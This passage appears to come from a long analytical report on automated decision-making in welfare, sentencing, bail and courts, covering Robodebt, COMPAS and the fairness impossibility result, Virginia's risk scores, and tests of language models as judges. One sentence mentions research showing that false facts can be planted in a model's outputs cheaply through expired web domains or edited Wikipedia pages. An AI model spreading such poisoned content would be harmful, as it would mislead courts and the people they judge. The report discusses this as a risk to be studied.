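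The High Court also ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant progressively, and raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, a judge asked whether people who could not afford a cellphone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). An accurate income check does not help someone who cannot submit an application. The National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year.

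The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the SRD grant as of 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had paused its plans for a permanent replacement until the ruling.

### What the cases prove

In the studies where formulas predicted as well as experts or better, researchers tested each formula against known outcomes. DHS and the Michigan agency applied averaging to people's incomes without first establishing how often it gave the right answer, so Robodebt and MiDAS do not refute those studies. Meehl's evidence gave the agencies no reason to trust an untested rule, and Coglianese and Lai's preconditions for automation would have ruled out both systems.

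Defenders of formulas cannot blame every failed system on poor testing. Smart Check's developers trained it on past outcomes, tested it for bias and corrected it, but it still did no better than caseworkers when used on real applicants. The general record of formulas is a reason to try one, but it does not show whether a city's own model will work.

The scandals are better evidence about institutions than about machine judgment. Robodebt's designers treated a simple calculation as proof and left claimants to check it. The government had also budgeted for the expected savings, which were A$1.7 billion over five years for the package that included Robodebt, mostly from the debts. Every correction would have reduced the savings, so the people best placed to stop the scheme had a reason not to look for errors. An agency under similar pressure may also misuse an accurate model, for instance by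 setting a cut-off that brings in more money.

Even without automation, an agency can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. Dutch officials did great damage by all applying the same harsh rule. Any uniform rule is dangerous if nobody can correct it, and automation makes such a rule easier to apply.

These cases cannot show how often automated systems fail, because journalists and inquiries investigate scandals, and systems that pay people correctly attract little attention. Some harmful systems may also go unnoticed because the people they affect do not complain. The cases also rarely show how often officials would have been wrong without the machine. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors and found bias in them too, but there is no published error rate for DHS's old manual reviews to compare with Robodebt's.

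The cases do support Green's warning that human oversight can fail to protect people from a bad system. Michigan's investigators made thousands of findings that the agency later reversed, and the Ombudsman's favourable report in 2017 helped Australian ministers defend Robodebt for two more years. The cases also suggest that a useful check requires someone to look into the facts before the agency demands money. Before Robodebt, DHS used much the same tax records without a comparable scandal, but when there was a mismatch, an officer first tried to find out what the person had really earned.

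## What went wrong with risk scores in sentencing

Unlike a bail judge, a sentencing judge punishes someone for a crime, and so must decide how much blame the person deserves and whether the circumstances call for mercy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists four purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (keeping the offender away from the public). A forecast of reoffending is directly relevant to segregation and can help plan rehabilitation, but it cannot show what punishment is proportionate to the crime.

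An offender's youth can be a reason for either a longer sentence or a shorter one. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft. The younger thief is more likely to offend again, so a risk score favours a longer sentence. Many judges would give a shorter one, because young people are more impulsive, more easily led by friends, and likely to grow out of crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a Virginia risk score in which being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison add only nine. Even with a more accurate forecast, the judge would still have to decide which consideration should matter more.

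### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using their criminal file and an interview. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. The table counts defendants as flagged if they scored above "low".

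| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was unbiased because its predictions were right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica answered that equal accuracy might satisfy judges, the product's main customers, but would look very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

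Both sides had their figures right. The two measures are linked by a formula with four terms:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend
- *FNR*, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag
- *FPR*, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

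In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool flags (1 − *FNR*) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 600 people, and half of group A reoffend but 40 percent of group B do. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it labels high risk reoffend, and it fails to flag 35 percent of those who reoffend.

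| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Correctly flagged | 195 | 156 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 104 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 130 of 300, or 43% | 104 of 360, or 29% |

The same share of flags is correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who would not reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. Researchers call this an impossibility result because, when reoffending rates differ between groups, no tool can equalise all three measures unless its flags are never wrong. A court could require group A's false-positive rate to match group B's 29 percent, but if 60 percent of flags were still correct, the tool would then miss 57 percent of group A's reoffenders instead of 35 percent.

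Putting ProPublica's figures into the formula gives base rates of about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. A gap that large makes very different false-positive rates likely, even if nobody designed the score to treat the groups differently.

A judge can use Northpointe's measure to decide how far to trust a flag. ProPublica's measure is the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend is flagged anyway. That chance matters more when a flag leads to prison than when it leads to drug treatment, because prison does much more harm to people who are wrongly flagged.

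ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap remains, but it lowers the share of people flagged by COMPAS who were arrested again. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that share as 61 percent. If both error rates stayed exactly the same, the corrected share would be about 52 percent.

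### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A court could bring the false-positive rates closer together by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. The computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues objected in 2017 that fairness constraints like this "sacrifice some degree of public safety", because they release some people with higher scores and hold others with lower ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this loss of safety may be an illusion. Courts measure a tool's accuracy by rearrests, and if police are quicker to arrest Black people, a constraint that makes the tool worse at predicting rearrests could make it better at predicting actual crime.

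In an invented example, a court stops flagging 100 people in group A as high risk and flags 100 people in group B instead. Police would have rearrested 30 of the people in group A and 25 of those in group B, so by its records, the court misses five more reoffenders than before.

| | Group A: commit a crime | Group B: commit a crime | Effect of the change on offenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police catch 75% of offenders in A, 50% in B | 40 | 50 | 10 more |
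| Police catch 50% of offenders in both | 60 | 50 | 10 fewer |

The court would see 30 and 25 rearrests in both cases, so it could not tell from its records whether the constraint protects the public or endangers it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that reliable figures on who commits crimes do not exist, only figures on who gets arrested. This undermines confident claims that fairness makes the public less safe, but these data alone cannot rule that out either. Other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, might narrow the range of possible effects.

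Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that COMPAS adds bias of its own, though this argument is weaker than their one about rearrest as a target. Using three methods that compare people with similar recorded characteristics, they found that Black defendants received risk scores 12 to 19 percent higher than others. They attribute the difference to race itself, but that conclusion depends on having matched people on everything relevant, which is difficult with a tool that can draw on 136 inputs, many of them from an interview. The higher scores are also not necessarily wrong. Flags on Black defendants in Broward County were correct slightly more often than flags on white defendants, so COMPAS did not obviously exaggerate Black defendants' risk of rearrest.

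### State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after ProPublica's story, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on whether judges could use COMPAS. Prosecutors in La Crosse had accused the defendant, Eric Loomis, of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk score. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

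The report containing the score warned that the score was not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use it in choosing the sentence.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because the method was secret. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and could argue that the score was wrong. This lets a defendant correct the record but doesn't protect him from mistakes in the formula. Loomis could have shown that he had 11 arrests, not 12, without learning whether the difference affected his score. The secrecy also hampered the court. It allowed COMPAS to use gender because it thought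 this made the scores more accurate, but the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

His second argument was that COMPAS judged him by data about other people. Wisconsin's corrections department accepts that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. Grove and Meehl's point about Russian roulette answers only part of this objection, because odds drawn from a group are relevant to what one person will do but not to how much that person is to blame. The court held that a sentence could still be individual if the judge weighed the score alongside other facts.

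The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison, how severe the sentence is, or whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the developer has kept the method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
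- some studies suggest that the scores may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk
- the scores compare defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet tested them on Wisconsin's population, and they need regular updating
- the developer built COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings tell judges to be careful but not how to adjust. A judge who reads that a score of 8 may overstate a Black defendant's risk has no way to know whether 7 or 4 would be fairer. The line between permitted and forbidden uses is also hard to follow. The court let judges use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison but said that scores may not determine who goes there, although for a borderline offender these are the same decision. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not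 "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell the difference, because a judge who relied on a score can usually find other reasons for the sentence.

### What judges did with scores in Virginia

Virginia offers better evidence about what happens when judges have both a score and discretion. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to keep 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to choose them. From July 2002, courts across the state used the score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was below a cut-off, the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, or a shorter jail term in place of prison, but the judge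 could ignore this recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, though they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it was made.

They measured the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after 2002 for people who were eligible for a score and people who were not, so that any statewide change in sentencing would cancel out. They found no net change in how many eligible people went to jail or prison, or for how long, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. The state had designed the score only to spare people jail, but judges apparently also counted it against those who scored too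 high to be recommended for an alternative.

The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years did not fall, even though moving prison time towards riskier people should have reduced crime. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point.

A separate score for sex offenders was introduced in 2001. High scores allowed judges to exceed the normal maximum in the guidelines, but sentences for rape then unexpectedly became about 24 percent shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some protection if the public later criticised a lenient sentence. Albright gives a similar explanation for how Kentucky's judges treated recommendations.

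### Leniency to the young

Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result on crime to judges' leniency toward young defendants. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison. Relative to older defendants, young defendants still became 4 percentage points more likely to be sent to jail or prison after courts adopted the score, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent.

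Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. The gap between younger and older defendants' chances of incarceration would have widened by 15 percentage points, and the gap between their sentence lengths would have grown by roughly half. The researchers did not estimate how much crime this would have prevented, because nobody can observe what people in prison would have done outside.

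The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The effect on incarceration depends on what "following the score" means, and the *Online Appendix* (2023) tests four definitions. If every low-risk defendant had avoided jail and prison, the share of eligible defendants incarcerated would have fallen by 19 points. The share would have risen by 5 points if low-risk defendants facing jail had avoided it, those facing prison had instead spent a year in jail, and high-risk defendants had received the average sentence for their score and guidelines. Under all four definitions, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 8 to 16 points relative to that of older ones. Under the most lenient definition, young people might still have gone to jail less often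 than before, but their rate would have fallen by less than older people's.

The study cannot prove why judges were lenient with young defendants. Mercy is a plausible reason, because judges were also more lenient with women and unemployed defendants than those defendants' risk scores suggested. If so, some of the judges' apparent prediction errors were deliberate choices. Stevenson and Doleac think the same may be true in bail cases.

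In using their discretion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to be lenient with Black defendants with high scores than with white defendants with the same scores. The score had no detectable effect on racial gaps across the state, but in the courts that responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants. A machine that decided alone would have removed the judges' unequal leniency, along with their leniency towards young defendants.

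Judges also paid less attention to the score over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges spared 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40 percent later. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38 percent of Virginia's judges said they relied mainly on their own experience, and one judge compared using the score to going to a psychic.

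### The score, the target and the purpose

Some of these problems were faults in the scores. COMPAS was secret and had not been tested in Wisconsin, and other researchers have matched its accuracy with only two facts about each defendant. Virginia's score was public and the state had built it from local cases, but it predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. Virginia's score had a harder task than most, because it had to rank people with similar records and crimes. A more sophisticated machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more facts did little better, with an AUC of 0.591.

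Better modelling also cannot fix a score that predicts the wrong outcome. ProPublica's main measure of reoffending included minor offences such as driving with an expired licence, and records of these depend especially heavily on whom police stop. Virginia's score predicted new felony convictions, which leaves out trivial offences and charges that prosecutors drop. Within three years of sentencing, 12 to 16 percent of Virginia's nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction, but 33 to 40 percent had a new felony charge. Convictions are probably better evidence of crime, although they still depend on whom police catch and whom prosecutors pursue.

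Even a perfect forecast of actual crime would not resolve the conflict between predicting crime and deciding punishment. COMPAS was a poor fit for sentencing partly because its developer had built it for another purpose. Virginia's commission built its score for sentencing, but judges still had reasons to depart from it that no forecast could remove. A legislature could settle the matter by deciding how far youth should reduce a sentence. It could then either remove age from the score, making its forecasts less accurate, or keep age and let courts use the score only after setting the punishment.

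Indiana's Supreme Court chose something close to the second course in 2010. It held that scores should not determine the overall length of a sentence but could help decide "the manner in which a sentence is to be served". A judge might set a two-year sentence for a burglary based on its seriousness, then use the score to choose between drug treatment and close supervision. As long as judges fix the length first, the forecast doesn't affect their judgment of blame. Virginia's experience with the empty box is a reason to check that they do, by comparing sentence lengths before and after a court introduces a score.

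## Does the evidence carry over to general-purpose AI models?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns formulas that combine a few recorded facts to predict one outcome. A large language model reads and writes text, so an official can give it a whole case file and ask what to do. Meehl's results do not show that officials should defer to the model's answer, because the model lacks some of the properties that made formulas trustworthy. But it can find facts that nobody has entered in a database, which no formula can do.

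### What made the formulas trustworthy

A formula can beat the expert it copies mainly because it always gives the same answer for the same facts. A language model, by contrast, may recommend jail on one run and release on the next, because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. If it recommends jail for a certain defendant in 30 percent of runs, two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If a court ran the model 11 times and followed the majority, two such majority decisions would disagree only about 14 percent of the time. A court can also switch off the random choice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did when they tested a language model on bail cases.

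Neither step deals with differences in wording. Kentucky's scale adds seven points for a pending case however the police describe it. A language model's input is the description itself, so rewording the report may change the answer. An updated version of the model may also produce a different answer from the same report.

It is also harder to identify the inputs behind a language model's answer. A defence lawyer can list the twelve facts behind a Kentucky score. A language model's answer can depend on any word in the file, including a name or address that hints at the defendant's race, and on patterns in the text its developers trained it on. Outsiders can tamper with that text. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel described research by Google computer scientists in which someone could plant a false fact in a model's output by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains or by editing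 Wikipedia entries in Slovak.

The biggest gap is that general-purpose models lack a validated target. Researchers can check a pretrial score against missed court dates because its developers built it to predict them. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. When the model calls a defendant "high risk", the phrase does not correspond to any known rate of missed court dates.

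A court could fill this gap by running the model on past cases and comparing its answers with what defendants did. It would need cases that ended after the model's training, since the training data might otherwise include the outcomes. The selective labels problem would remain, and the court would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions. No such test is possible for some decisions. Asylum officials seldom learn what happened to the people they refused, and they cannot learn what would have happened to the people they accepted if they had sent them home.

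### Reading the whole file

In the Texas bail study, every exceptional ruling that Manchanda and colleagues looked up in the hearing records depended on something that was missing or wrong in the database. A language model could have read those records. It could also look for the facts about mental health and substance abuse that the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city used but the algorithm lacked.

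Language models already extract facts well from orderly documents. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used them to sort Canadian refugee decisions. On a benchmark of 600 decisions, 555 of them about refugee claims, two models gave different outcomes only once. Agreement does not prove that either model is right, because both can make the same mistake, and the study treats human review as essential. The benchmark listed the timing of the claim as unclear for 172 of the 555 decisions. Published decisions are also easier to read than raw files, which may contain contradictory statements and poor scans.

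Small error rates add up over a file. In a 2025 test on Polish legal documents, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more than 97 percent accurate at finding details such as dates, parties and procedural steps. If a model were 97 percent accurate on each of twelve facts, and its errors were independent, it would get all twelve right in only about 69 percent of files. But an official can check each fact against its source page, which is much easier than checking a recommendation.

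An agency could therefore have a language model collect the facts, have staff check them, and use a tested formula to combine them. Kuncel and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, except that here the model would do some of the gathering that people do well. The agency would still need to test whether the new facts improved the formula's predictions, since some of the facts that bail judges relied on did not help.

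Summaries are harder to check, because an official who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in AI models, includes a task in which a model summarizes an asylum file in at most 100 words for the officer who will assess the claimant's credibility. Such a summary could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the fact that made the claim believable.

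The audit also shows how an agency can look for bias. Its loan task changes the name in the file but keeps the finances the same. The invented applicant narrowly misses two of the lender's criteria, so a model could reasonably recommend either further review or refusal. If the recommendation changes consistently with the name, the name must have affected it. Borderline files suit this test because even a biased model may give every applicant the same answer when the case is clear.

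### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The calculation that produces a points score also explains it. A language model explains its answer by generating more text, which may not describe what produced the answer. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the legal scholar Eric Posner said that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments that may have little to do with how they reached a decision. He thinks judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones.

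A court can at least test a machine's reasons by removing a fact and running it again, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the fact. Suppose a model recommends jail, and the reason given is that the defendant missed two hearings. The court can delete the missed hearings from the file and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does not, the missed hearings were not necessary to the recommendation, although they might have been one of several facts that were each enough.

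A general-purpose model's fluent writing can hide weak reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), the source of the Polish extraction figure, tested three models on the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears Poland's public procurement appeals. GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 88.4 percent when it could consult legal sources. The rulings the models drafted had severe faults in their legal analysis, but some looked professional enough to convince a non-expert. Newer models would probably score higher, which would leave officials fewer mistakes to find but might also lead them to read the drafts less carefully.

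Expressions of doubt are not a reliable guide either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models and 35 physicians and psychologists judged whether people with neurodevelopmental disorders should get support. The models' self-descriptions were more intellectually humble than the clinicians' in about 98 percent of all model-clinician pairs, but this humility was unrelated to how consistent the decisions were. Among both models and clinicians, ratings of how well a patient functioned had no significant association with decisions about support. Seven models are too few to rule out an association, but the result gives an agency no reason to expect a model to reason more coherently than its staff.

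### Language models as judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Dane County judge's bail decisions with those of Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts the PSA uses, and asked for a decision and an explanation. It recommended needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge, among white and non-white defendants and among men and women. It did not clearly make up for this by identifying more people who went on to miss court or offend.

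This is good evidence against using Llama 3 in that way, but weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full file. Llama 3 had only the PSA's inputs, not the police account that the judge had, so it could not use its ability to read. Its instructions were also to require cash bail if the risks were "too high", with no cut-off specified, so it had to supply its own, which was harsh.

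Other experiments use invented cases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students in the same experiment had done. Posner and Saran could not find instructions that made GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In his lecture, Posner described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and made some errors. That experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, but a departure may be legitimate where the law gives judges discretion.

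Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than people's. The models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons hardly changed their decisions, but asking them to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid.

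One sentence in the instructions could therefore determine how much leniency every applicant gets. An agency that writes this sentence is making policy, just as it is when it chooses the cut-off for a risk score, and it should be as open about the wording as about the cut-off.

Rigidity is an advantage when a fixed rule applies. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories would sway eight models applying five immigration rules, such as a minimum income for sponsors. Across 9,449 trials, the stories changed outcomes by only 0.8 percentage points. Six models did not shift at all, and only Llama-3-8B, a small model, shifted by more than three points. No model shifted on the rule that asylum seekers must apply within 365 days, although those cases had the most extreme stories.

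American law excuses a late asylum claim in extraordinary circumstances, such as serious illness, so a story that is irrelevant under the experiment's simple rule might decide a real case. If the rule has no exceptions, an agency that knows the dates does not need a language model to apply it, because ordinary software can count the days without error. The agency needs a language model mainly to find the dates in the file, or to apply a standard that ordinary software cannot. There is much less evidence that models apply such standards well, because there is often no agreed right answer to test them against.

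All the models named in these studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their exam scores and reading errors are poor guides to what current models can do. Better models do not by themselves solve the problem of the missing target, and a court that adopts a better model still has to find out how often the model is wrong about that court's cases.

### Forecasts of public events

Forecasting contests provide the best evidence that language models can make good predictions. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In a separate Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie,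 according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

Officials therefore can't assume that a language model is worse than an expert at estimating probabilities. But the contests asked about events that many people follow and write about, so forecasters could look up how often similar events had happened and read the latest news. A defendant's file may be only a few pages long, and nobody has published anything about the defendant's plans. A better forecaster can't supply missing facts, which may be why the choice of method mattered so little in the Fragile Families Challenge.

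Contest organisers also eventually learn whether each event happened, so they can score every forecast. A court can't, because it never learns what jailed defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A forecast about a defendant can also lead to months in jail, and the defendant is owed a chance to answer it, while a forecast about an election rarely changes the result. The Metaculus results can't replace a test on bail cases, but they are a good reason to run one, by asking language models for a probability for each defendant and checking the forecasts for released defendants against what they did.

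### What courts and agencies allow

In November 2026, heads of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should do so in many cases, while the heads of OpenAI and of Meta's AI work argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Courts and agencies face a narrower question about existing systems, and they have answered it differently from one another.

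India may adopt one of the strictest rules. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* for comment. The regulations would cover every court and tribunal in the country. No court could reach a judgment, order or finding by algorithm alone, and any AI output on a verdict or sentence would be only advisory. The draft would also ban AI risk scores for any purpose, including bail, flight risk, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax these bans.

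Under the same draft, courts would presume in favour of adopting AI for other work. With approval and supervision, they could use it for legal research, translation and document summaries. A judge could not excuse a bad decision by blaming the system. Court officers would have to take reasonable care to verify its output, but the responsible officer could skip this step if they recorded their reasons in writing.

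These rules restrict the form of the machine's influence more than the amount. They would bar a judge from seeing a bail score even if the tool had predicted more accurately than local judges in a fair test, so the judge would have to make the same prediction unaided. But a judge who read only an AI summary of a long file might depend on the machine more than one who saw a score beside the full record.

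UK law in force since February 2026 lets public bodies automate many significant decisions, so a machine may decide a benefit claim. For judges in England and Wales, however, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Scottish Legal News also reports that the government plans to try out AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial.

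Judges in the United States already use AI to help draft rulings. Althouse (2026), a legal blogger, quotes a Washington Post report that more than 60 percent of surveyed judges had used AI in their work. Althouse asks what the judges understood by "used", and the figure doesn't mean that 60 percent let AI write their opinions. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, described having a tool produce a chronology of events that would take a law clerk up to an hour. In February 2026 the appeals court that reviewed one of his cases commented on an interview he had given about using AI, and quoted a senator's statement that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

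Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, describe a further step called "simulated judgments", in which a language model helps produce the opinion itself while the judge controls the reasoning and remains responsible for the result. The American Arbitration Association has gone beyond drafting with an AI-driven platform for private disputes. Posner's lecture raised the possibility that AI judging will take hold in private disputes before it does in the courts.

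California's judges are testing an AI assistant, and people in court will not know whether it is reviewing their case, according to Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*. They cannot tell from a signed opinion how much of it came from a machine, and if they do not know that an assistant summarised the file, they have no reason to ask what the summary left out.

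## How oversight can avoid both rubber-stamping and reflexive override

Most public bodies that use a machine for serious decisions keep an official in charge of the result. That official may rubber-stamp the machine's output, approving it without a check that could have changed the result, or reflexively override it because of habit, distrust or a striking detail, without information that improves the decision. Reducing one of these failures can make the other worse. If a manager tells staff to question the machine more often, they may catch more of its mistakes but also overturn more of its correct decisions.

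### Why officials approve too much

Automation bias can make an official miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine against the evidence in the file. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make this bias worse. An official who must close 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and agreeing with the machine is quicker than checking it.

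In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers than on tools that helped them think. Those who had come to rely on the tools were later worse at spotting the tools' errors, even obvious ones. Spatola also cites an analysis finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. A three-page explanation is therefore unlikely to help an official who has five minutes.

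A more accurate machine can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability to interview. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters used an AI tool that was right about 85 percent of the time, others used one that was right about 75 percent, and both groups knew their tool's accuracy.

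Recruiters with the better tool spent less time on each application, followed the tool more often, and made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the worse one. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, not in a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. The experiment gives agencies little reason to buy a worse tool, but an agency that upgrades its tool should test its reviewers again, because they may check less than they used to.

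Officials may also agree with a machine they don't trust, because agreeing protects them from blame. Albright tested whether this explained the rise in lenient bail decisions after Kentucky's 2011 law. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so a new recommendation that only conveyed information should have changed nothing. If the recommendation protected judges from blame, they should have made lenient decisions more often for the defendants it covered.

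Those decisions rose by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off, and by about 15 percentage points among defendants who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to recognise that this second group was low-risk. These results are consistent with protection from blame, but Albright could not observe the judges' motives. Some may have thought they ought to follow the legislature's recommendation.

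Fear of blame can lead officials to override recommendations as well as follow them. Albright describes a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. An official who fears similar criticism will hesitate to overrule a harsh recommendation. Overruling a lenient one is safer, because nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The same official may therefore rubber-stamp harsh recommendations and reflexively override lenient ones.

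### Why officials overrule too much

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it. In the first experiment, 361 people used eight facts about each of a set of real business students to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

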